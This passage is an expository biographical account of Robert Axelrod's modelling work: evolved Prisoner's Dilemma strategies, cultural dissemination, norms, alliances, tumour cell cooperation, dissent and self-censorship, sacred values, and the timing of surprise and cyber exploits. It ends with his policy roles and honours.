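After running tournaments between strategies written by people, Axelrod asked whether good strategies could evolve from random ones. He used Holland's genetic algorithm, a search method that improves a population of candidate solutions by selection, crossover and mutation. He described the experiment in *Evolving New Strategies* (1987).

He limited it to strategies based on the last three moves. Each move has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible recent histories, and a strategy needs one letter for each, C for cooperate or D for defect. Six more letters encode three assumed moves before the game began, so a string of 70 letters is a complete strategy. TIT FOR TAT, for example, has a C for the 32 histories in which the other player has just cooperated and a D for the other 32. There are 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, such strings. A computer checking 100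 a second since the universe began would have checked about 4 percent of them by now, based on today's estimate of the universe's age.

As opponents, Axelrod used eight entries from the second tournament. A strategy's results against these eight were enough to predict its overall tournament score almost perfectly. Each run began with twenty random strings and repeated the following steps for 50 generations:

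1. Each string plays a game of 151 moves against each of the eight opponents.
2. A string with an average score gets one mating. A string one standard deviation above the average gets two, and a string one standard deviation below gets none.
3. Each pair of parents produces two offspring by crossover, in which the computer cuts both strings at the same place and swaps the ends. If it cuts a string of 70 Cs and a string of 70 Ds after the third letter, one child has three Cs and 67 Ds, and the other has three Ds and 67 Cs.
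4. Mutation changes an occasional letter, on average one for every two offspring.

In most of Axelrod's forty runs, the typical strategy ended up doing about as well as TIT FOR TAT and behaving much like it. In 95 percent of cases, the evolved strategies made the same choice that TIT FOR TAT would have made.

In eleven runs the typical strategy did substantially better than TIT FOR TAT, scoring at least 450 compared with 428. These strategies were not "nice", since they defected on the first move and sometimes on the second. They used the other player's reaction to judge whether they could exploit it. They gained more from one exploitable opponent than they lost with two others. Axelrod warned that they would probably do worse against other opponents. If the opponents could also die out, the exploited one would become rare and the strategies would lose their advantage.

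In his memoir, Axelrod presents the experiment as a test of whether TIT FOR TAT's success depended on the rules of the tournaments. The forty runs are weak evidence because the opponents came from the tournament. Ten more runs, in which the evolving strategies played only one another, are a better test. Cooperation fell at first, because random strategies hardly respond to the other player, and the best reply to an unresponsive player is to defect. After ten or twenty generations, strategies that reciprocated cooperation began to spread, and average scores rose. Reciprocity could therefore emerge without any strategies submitted by people, at least in a population of twenty.

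### Why neighbours stay different

Axelrod's best-known agent-based model concerns why cultural differences remain even though people who interact tend to become more alike. Earlier explanations relied on outside disturbances. In a 1997 article, Axelrod showed that differences could last even if the only process involved made neighbours more similar.

The actors are villages on a square grid, each with up to four neighbours. A village's culture is a list of features, such as language, religion and style of dress. Each feature has several possible traits, so French and German would be traits of the feature "language". The computer assigns the traits at random and then repeats one rule, which *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1995) sets out step by step. The computer picks a village, one of its neighbours and a feature. If the two villages have the same trait for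 that feature, the first village copies the neighbour's trait for one of the features on which they differ. Otherwise, nothing happens.

The chance of interaction is therefore equal to the share of features that the villages have in common. Two villages that agree on two features out of five have a 40 percent chance of interacting when the computer picks them. If they interact, they then agree on three, and the chance rises to 60 percent. Villages with nothing in common never influence each other. They may still come to share a trait if one of them copies it from another village, but this happens less often as each area becomes uniform. The run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture*, a mathematical analysis, proves that every run eventually reaches such a state.

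More traits per feature lead to more surviving cultures, as one might expect, but more features lead to fewer. The starting conditions help explain the second effect. With five features and fifteen traits for each, the probability that two random neighbours have nothing in common is (14/15)⁵, or 71 percent. With fifteen features it is 36 percent, so many more neighbours can begin to influence each other. Axelrod tried nine combinations of numbers of features and traits on a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs for each. In five of the combinations, every run ended in a single culture.

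The size of the territory had the most surprising effect. As it increased, the number of cultures first rose and then fell. One likely reason is that a large territory takes longer to stabilize, which gives traits more time to cross boundaries before the boundaries become permanent.

Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein tested Axelrod's results by building his rule into Sugarscape, their own much larger simulation. The two programs' results were statistically indistinguishable in eleven of twelve comparisons. The exception was the 20 by 20 grid, where Axelrod's program ended with an average of about 16 cultures and theirs with about 9. Axtell and colleagues had left one apparently trivial difference between the programs, the order in which villages took their turns, and found that it affected the results.

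More seriously, the differences last only if nothing else changes. Flache and Macy (2011), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, note that in later studies diversity collapsed once villages occasionally changed a trait at random. A single change can give two completely different neighbours something in common, and they can then converge. In their own version, Flache and Macy combined the preference for similar neighbours with social influence from the surrounding group, which made diversity much more robust. They conclude that cultures may survive because groups can discourage experiments, which is quite different from Axelrod's explanation.

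### Two books on complexity

*The Complexity of Cooperation* collects seven of Axelrod's studies from 1986 to 1996, including those on evolving strategies, noise and culture. He wanted to go beyond two players and a single choice between cooperating and defecting.

In one chapter, Axelrod examines how a group can enforce a norm without a central authority. In the norms game, a player can gain by breaking a rule, which slightly hurts everyone else. Others who notice may punish the offender, but they lose something by doing so. Players who leave the punishing to others therefore do better than those who punish, and because successful players have more offspring, the norm tends to collapse. Axelrod then let players also punish anyone who had ignored an offence. This "metanorm" prevented the norm from collapsing in his simulations.

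In another chapter, Axelrod and Scott Bennett, then a graduate student, tried to explain how countries choose sides. They scored pairs of European countries on ethnic composition, religion, border disputes, type of government and recent wars. They gave more weight to strong countries and assumed that each country would switch sides if it fit better with the countries on the other side. With data from 1936, the model placed fifteen of seventeen countries on the correct side in the Second World War. The exceptions were Poland and Portugal.

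Axelrod puts the odds of doing so well by chance at about one in 200. Seventeen countries can form two camps in 65,536 ways, and 154 of these have at most two countries in the wrong camp. The model predicted two possible line-ups, so the chance of at least one coming this close is about 308 in 65,536, or one in 213. The match is encouraging, but this calculation treats each country's choice as a coin toss, and Axelrod and Bennett chose their five factors already knowing how the war had turned out.

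Axelrod and Cohen drew practical advice from this kind of research in *Harnessing Complexity* (2000). They argue that managers should use complexity by managing how an organization adapts, instead of trying to remove complexity or predict its effects, as managers often do. This means deciding how much variety to keep, who should interact with whom, and which people or practices others should copy. An organization that copies only its current best performers improves quickly but soon runs out of new ideas. The genetic algorithm has the same problem if only the best strings have offspring. The book was a finalist for a management prize in 2001. Axelrod had insisted on being first author because he was better known, but he now thinks Cohen should have been, since the subject was Cohen's field.

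### Sex and cancer

Hamilton later asked Axelrod to help explain why so many species reproduce sexually. In many of these species only the females bear offspring, so an asexual population could grow up to twice as fast. Hamilton thought that sex protected against parasites, which evolve quickly to match their hosts. Sexually produced offspring differ from their parents, so parasites adapted to the parents are less well adapted to the offspring. The equations were unmanageable with more than two or three genetic markers, so Axelrod, Hamilton and the computer science student Reiko Tanese used a genetic algorithm to simulate hosts and parasites evolving together. In the simulation, sex could overcome the full twofold disadvantage. *Nature* and *Science* rejected the paper, and it appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) in 1990. Another team later reproduced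 and extended the model from the published description. Axelrod calls the theory one of the leading explanations of sex, though the simulation shows only that parasites could be the reason for it.

The cancer work began in 2006, when Axelrod visited the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest, his former research assistant, and saw her simulation of a growing tumour. Researchers generally seemed to assume that one line of cells must acquire every mutation it needs to escape the body's controls. Axelrod suggested that different lines could share the work. One might release a substance that attracts blood vessels and another a substance that promotes growth, and both would benefit from being neighbours. Each cell does only what helps itself, so this is not a Prisoner's Dilemma and needs no reciprocity. He published the idea in *PNAS* that year with the oncologist Kenneth Pienta and his brother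 David, a geneticist. Axelrod writes that laboratory work has since confirmed cooperation between tumour cells, and in 2019 the US National Cancer Institute listed its role among nine questions for possible funding. Pienta has spoken of a "paradigm shift", though as a co-author he is not a neutral judge. The hypothesis also implies that doctors might treat cancer by disrupting this cooperation, but that claim needs separate evidence.

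### Dissent and self-censorship

Axelrod was still publishing models in November 2025, when *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) appeared in *PNAS*. Its model of political dissent simulates a population under a single authority, such as a government, an employer or a social media platform. Each person has a desired level of dissent, *d*, between 0 and 1, and a boldness, *b*, which is the weight they put on speaking freely compared with avoiding punishment. They then choose how much dissent to express. The authority sets its tolerance *t*, surveillance *v* and punishment severity *s*. It notices dissent of strength *a* with probability *v* + (1 − *v*)*a*, so stronger dissent is easier to detect.

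Suppose every offence above the tolerated level brings the same punishment. Speaking freely is then worth the risk if

*b*(*d* − *t*) > *s*[*v* + (1 − *v*)*d*].

If *b* = 2, *t* = 0.2, *v* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, then for someone with a desired dissent of 0.4, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.7, so that person limits their dissent to the tolerated level of 0.2. For someone with a desired dissent of 0.8, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.9, so that person speaks out. A uniform punishment therefore silences moderates before it silences the most committed.

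If the punishment instead grows with the offence, the pattern reverses. When the punishment is *s* times the amount by which the act exceeds the tolerated level, with *s* at 2.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the best choice is to express no more than 0.4. The moderate speaks freely, and the person who wanted to express 0.8 expresses only half of that.

In principle, the authority can always silence everyone without punishing anyone, by tolerating no dissent, seeing everything and making a sufficiently severe and credible threat. But a real authority may not know how people will react, or be able to impose such a policy at once. The simulated authority therefore starts with moderate settings, makes small random changes and keeps those that reduce the combined burden of dissent and punishment. In one run with 100,000 people, it first became more tolerant to avoid the burden of punishing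 most of the population. It then gradually lowered its tolerance while raising surveillance and severity. People dissented less and less, and by round 5,000 almost no dissent was left.

The main result is that when people were bold enough on average and their desire to dissent was moderate, the authority almost never managed to suppress dissent and ended up tolerating nearly all of it. In less bold populations it succeeded, and it punished on a large scale only after most people had already fallen silent. Daymude and colleagues infer that early, widespread defiance may deter an authority from harsher policies. They illustrate the model with real cases, such as self-censorship by Hong Kong's Twitter users after a new security law, but these do not test the result about boldness. The main model also leaves out people's influence on one another. In preliminary simulations that included it, this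 influence alone did not enable a small, bold minority to set off wider defiance.

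## Policy work, honours and public statements

In March 1968, with his dissertation almost finished, Axelrod joined the presidential campaign of Senator Eugene McCarthy, who opposed the Vietnam War. He did research for the speechwriters for five months. That April, the United States and North Vietnam each listed cities where they would hold peace talks, but no city was on both lists. In his memoir, Axelrod recalls noticing that France was the only country with embassies from both sides that neither list covered. He took this as a hint that Washington would accept Paris but did not want to propose it. He therefore didn't suggest that McCarthy criticize the American list, in case President Johnson then felt obliged to reject Paris. The two sides soon agreed to meet there.

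Axelrod thinks this silence may have been his largest contribution to public affairs. A diplomatic record from that month supports his reading of the list, because an American envoy told the Soviet ambassador that Hanoi would reject any capital the Americans named. But nobody can know whether a speech by McCarthy would have changed anything.

In November 1969 Axelrod helped organize the Vietnam Moratorium's march on Washington, which drew more than 250,000 people. He took charge of security, obtained the police plan for the day and worked in a "rumor center" that the organizers ran jointly with Nixon's White House. Both sides wanted a peaceful march, although they disagreed about the war.

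### Arms control and peacekeeping

Axelrod travelled to the Soviet Union for two committees of the National Academy of Sciences. From 1985 to 1991 he served on one that arranged joint research with Soviet social scientists. From 1988 to 1991 he also sat on the Committee on International Security and Arms Control. Its members, mostly physicists, met Soviet scientists and retired generals to discuss issues their governments were not yet ready to take up, including a ban on attacking nuclear reactors in wartime. A retired Soviet general advised them to put the ban in a treaty, because the Soviet military would treat a statement by the two governments as advice it could ignore.

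Axelrod believes that these meetings helped Mikhail Gorbachev develop the policies that ended the Cold War. He refers to a history of such contacts but names no Soviet decision that his committee changed. His ideas did reach Soviet readers through an excerpt from *The Evolution of Cooperation*, which his curriculum vitae lists in a 1988 book on "new thinking" published simultaneously in English and Russian.

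In 1995 United Nations peacekeepers invited Axelrod to Vienna to meet influential people from most of the warring parties in the former Yugoslavia. He explained the Prisoner's Dilemma and argued that reciprocity could work because the parties would have to deal with one another for a long time. He had no good answer when one participant objected that he was assuming players of equal power who could not annihilate each other, or when another pointed out that his game had only two players while the conflict had seven local and five international ones.

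The first objection is more serious, because a side that expects to destroy its opponent has little reason to fear later retaliation. Axelrod spent part of the next year on models in which one side could be wiped out, but found nothing better than what economists already used to study price wars. He came to see rivalries in which both sides expect to go on living with each other as fundamentally different from those in which at least one side does not.

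### Sacred values

In February 2007 Axelrod travelled to the Middle East to interview leaders on all sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. He went with the anthropologist Scott Atran and Richard Davis, who had worked on terrorism at the National Security Council. Their paper, *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007), appeared in *Science* that August. They call a value, such as a claim to a homeland, sacred if people will not trade it against material costs and benefits.

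Axelrod's early measure of conflict of interest did not allow for sacred values. Under that measure, adding money to a deal could only help, because it gave the two sides more outcomes that both would accept. When a sacred value is at stake, money can make agreement less likely. A refugee offered money to give up the right to return may conclude that the other side thinks the claim was always for sale, and feel insulted.

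In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how Israeli and Palestinian participants responded to proposed compromises. When participants considered an issue sacred, a material incentive to compromise increased violent opposition to the compromise, while symbolic compromises by the adversary reduced it. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) drew on surveys of random samples from three groups with a stake in the conflict, which are better evidence than the usual experiments on American college students. Atran and Axelrod also interviewed leaders to compare their responses with their constituents'. According to Axelrod, the leaders too indicated that a symbolic concession such as an apology could soften the outrage that a material offer provokes.

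*Reframing Sacred Values* advises negotiators to show respect and to apologize for what they sincerely regret. It also suggests ways for a side to change its position without renouncing what it holds sacred. The side can drop outmoded claims, use the ambiguity in a value, or temporarily put one value ahead of another. For example, a government might keep an unattainable demand but postpone it indefinitely.

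The surveys support the claim about insults better than the hope for a settlement, because they record only how people react to a proposed deal. No negotiation has yet tested whether an apology would lead to a lasting settlement. Axelrod is not sure that the *Science* article "got much traction in the Middle East".

In the interviews, Mousa Marzook, the deputy head of the political bureau of Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, told the visitors that peace was possible if Israel withdrew to its 1967 borders and allowed a Palestinian state. A younger colleague, Osama Hamdan, contradicted him in front of them, saying there would be war. In 2009 the leader of Hamas, Khaled Mashal, told them he felt in his heart that peace with Israel was possible, but only with a balance of power. The leader of another armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, said he would never accept Israel's existence.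 The visitors could tell that the groups differed and that Hamas was divided, but not how sincere anyone was.

Elliott Abrams, President George W. Bush's Middle East adviser, had objected to the first trip. By Axelrod's account, Abrams threatened to sue them for giving aid and comfort to terrorists, saying that although he could not win, their legal fees would consume their life savings. Atran offered to brief him afterwards. American officials were not allowed to talk to Hamas, so this was a rare chance to hear how its leaders were thinking. Abrams relented, and the travellers reported to the White House on their return. Atran's offer addressed the government's need for information, but not the worry that a visit from well-known Americans gives an armed group standing. In 2010 Axelrod and Atran defended such meetings in a *New York Times* article, "Why We Talk to Terrorists".

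### When to use a secret weapon

Their host in Israel was Itzik Ben-Israel, a retired general who told Axelrod that he had used one of his models in a war. The model came from Axelrod's 1979 article on the timing of surprise. Axelrod's favourite example was the German spies Britain controlled during the Second World War. The British had them send accurate reports for years, then used them in 1944 to mislead Germany about where the Allies would land. Using the spies sooner would have wasted them on something minor, but every month of waiting gave Germany another chance to discover the deception.

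In 1982 Ben-Israel was an operations officer in the Israeli air force, which had secret weapons that could be used against Syrian missiles in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Israeli doctrine was to save them for a larger war. Ben-Israel says that he put his own estimates into Axelrod's model, found that Israel should use the weapons at once and persuaded his superiors. Israel shot down 87 Syrian planes and lost none. Axelrod had taken up the subject for peaceful purposes, but this is the clearest case of anyone using his mathematics to make a military decision. Ben-Israel's recollection is the only evidence that the model influenced the decision.

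Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to zero-day exploits, which take advantage of software flaws that the defender does not yet know about. Rumen Iliev was a postdoctoral fellow at Michigan. The model describes an exploit by two probabilities:

- Stealth (*S*) is the probability that the exploit will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence (*P*) is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it now.

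The attacker also knows what is at stake today, but not what will be at stake later, only how often different stakes occur. Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, like the roll of a die. The attacker chooses a threshold and uses the exploit only when the stakes reach it. Let *p* be the chance of that in any year, *G* the average stakes when it happens and *w* the weight of next year's gains relative to this year's. The value of the exploit, *V*, is then

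*V* = *p*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*)*wPV*.

The first part covers years in which the attacker uses the exploit, gains *G* and may be able to use it again. The second covers years of waiting. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *pG* / [1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*)].

With *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.4, the thresholds compare as follows:

| Threshold | Chance of use each year | Average stakes when used | Value of the exploit |
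|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

The best policy is to wait for a 3. An attacker who holds out for a 6 has an even chance of losing the exploit before one comes up.

The equation also shows that using the exploit now lowers its expected future value by *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, so the attacker should use it when today's stakes are higher than that. Here the loss is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so the attacker should act when the stakes are 3 but not when they are 2. If stealth rises to 0.8, the same as persistence, using the exploit loses no future value, and the attacker should use it whatever the stakes. If persistence is very low, there is little future value to protect, and the attacker should again act at once. The attacker should be more patient when very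 high stakes are possible but rare. For example, if the six outcomes are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker should wait for at least 8, the fourth-lowest.

A quiet period is therefore poor evidence of safety, since an opponent may be saving its best exploits for a serious crisis. Axelrod and Iliev also expect the growing trade in exploits to make attackers less patient. As more people search for flaws, someone else is more likely to find a given one, so an unused exploit is less likely to remain usable.

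Axelrod and Iliev's best-known case is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges there. Its stealth was good, because it sped up some centrifuges in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing unusual, and it escaped detection for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev judge that its persistence was low, because it relied on four zero-day exploits. The stakes were high, since a delay was worth far more before Iran could make a nuclear weapon than afterwards. All of this favoured using Stuxnet as soon as possible, as apparently happened.

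The judgment about persistence is doubtful. Axelrod and Iliev report that researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of a large set of browser flaws within three years. At that rate, the chance that four unrelated flaws would all escape rediscovery for three years is at least 81 percent (0.95⁴). Stuxnet did not exploit browsers, so the figure may not apply, but the example shows how much the model depends on numbers that an attacker has to guess. Stuxnet's code also escaped from Natanz, which weakened the precedent against industrial sabotage and alerted other countries to the danger. Axelrod and Iliev concede that the attackers may have given these effects too little weight. They estimate that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by about six months.

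Three of Axelrod and Iliev's four cases fit the model. In the fourth, China cut off exports of rare-earth minerals during a dispute with Japan in 2010, and importing countries developed other supplies in response. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for a more important occasion. That may be good advice, but if they count a poor fit as the attacker's mistake, the cases can't test the model and can only illustrate it.

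Axelrod visited Israel about six months before Stuxnet became public. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told him that he had read Axelrod's book on cooperation, "but we're not ready for that yet". Netanyahu asked how to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but Axelrod and his fellow visitors had no suggestions.

### How to calm a cyber conflict

In *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict*, Axelrod (2022) discussed why de-escalation is difficult in cyber conflicts. During the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow could see American forces go on high alert and later stand down, but cyber forces usually give no such visible sign. The victim of a cyber attack may not know who launched it, the damage may spread far beyond the target, and the two sides may disagree about what counts as an escalation. There are also few agreed norms for judging a response.

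His main advice for a crisis is to answer each attack with something slightly weaker, as a generous version of TIT FOR TAT would. He also advises governments to make it easy for an opponent to stop, which they can do by responding in private, avoiding attacks on the other side's core values and accepting responsibility for their own part in the crisis. Accepting responsibility makes it harder for a government to rally its public for more fighting, so the opponent has reason to believe the admission. Sometimes the best response is to say nothing. When Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria did not acknowledge the attack and so avoided pressure to retaliate.

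Before a crisis, governments should also build cyber weapons that they can switch off, keep them under central control and be able to restrain allies and patriotic hackers. They should keep hotlines open too. Axelrod told a meeting in Shanghai that China had twice shut down its military hotline with the United States in times of tension. The head of the Chinese delegation, Lu Chuanying, replied that people do not want to talk to someone who has insulted them. Axelrod took this as a reason to avoid insults, much as he had in the Middle East.

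The advice about weaker replies is the hardest to follow, for reasons Axelrod gives. It works only if the opponent can tell that the reply was weaker, and the two sides may have no common scale for comparing actions. A government would probably have to explain what it was doing, which again requires a working hotline.

In 2014 and 2015 Axelrod spent a year at the State Department, where he found it hard to influence anything. He proposed that promotion boards consider whether projects a diplomat had started years earlier had lasted, so that diplomats would have a reason to think beyond their current supervisor. The official in charge rejected the proposal because his task was to simplify the process, not improve it.

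### Honours and what they changed

Axelrod's paper with Hamilton won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize for an outstanding article in *Science*, and the National Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 1986. He held a MacArthur Fellowship from 1987 to 1992. The MacArthur Foundation highlights his finding that cooperation based on reciprocity is often highly effective. He used the unconditional funding mainly to buy time away from teaching, which let him join the arms control committee he had earlier turned down for lack of time.

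The fellowship and the other honours also raised his standards. He decided that the best research is hundreds of times more valuable than routine work, and looked for projects that might prove extremely valuable. The search often left him feeling paralysed, which he thinks may have come from competing with his own past success. He still published the simulation of sex and parasites in those years and began his study of wartime alliances.

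In 1990 the National Academy of Sciences gave Axelrod its first award for behavioural research relevant to preventing nuclear war. He was already a member of the Academy and sat on its committee on the same subject. Axelrod cites some evidence that such research is relevant, a study by the political scientist Paul Huth of 58 attempts between 1885 and 1983 to deter an immediate attack. Defenders who matched the attacker's military preparations had a 33 percent better chance of success than those who did less or more. Huth did not run an experiment, however, so defenders able to match an attacker may have differed from the others in other ways.

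Axelrod was president of the American Political Science Association in 2006 and 2007. ARTIS International, a research group he belongs to, says he made interdisciplinary work the theme of his term. He also won a grant to study how best to do such work, and later contributed to a book on the subject. Elinor Ostrom's biographical essay on him appeared in one of the association's journals during his presidency. She thought distress about threats to peace drove him, which fits how he used the time the fellowship gave him. She was a sympathetic observer, since she too studied how people cooperate without a central authority, and Axelrod counts her research on shared resources among the important extensions of his own.

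In 2013, Axelrod won the Johan Skytte Prize, a leading award in political science, for having changed "our presumptions about the preconditions for human cooperation". He also received the National Medal of Science, which Society for Science dates to 2012 and his curriculum vitae to 2014. The National Science Foundation lists it as the 2012 medal, which President Barack Obama presented on November 20, 2014. Axelrod writes that no political scientist had won it before, but that depends on whether one counts Herbert Simon, who had a doctorate in political science and received the medal in 1986.

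Axelrod retired in 2019 with an emeritus title named after Hamilton. In 2022 he received the Boris Mints Prize, which recognizes a "proven contribution to the welfare of a significant number of communities worldwide". Axelrod himself writes that it is hard to say whether his policy work had any discernible impact. In the last chapter of his memoir, he says his biggest contribution was helping people avoid the "zero-sum fallacy", the belief that every rivalry is a zero-sum game. He hopes his work will help with problems such as climate change, nuclear proliferation and threats to democracy, but does not mention artificial intelligence.
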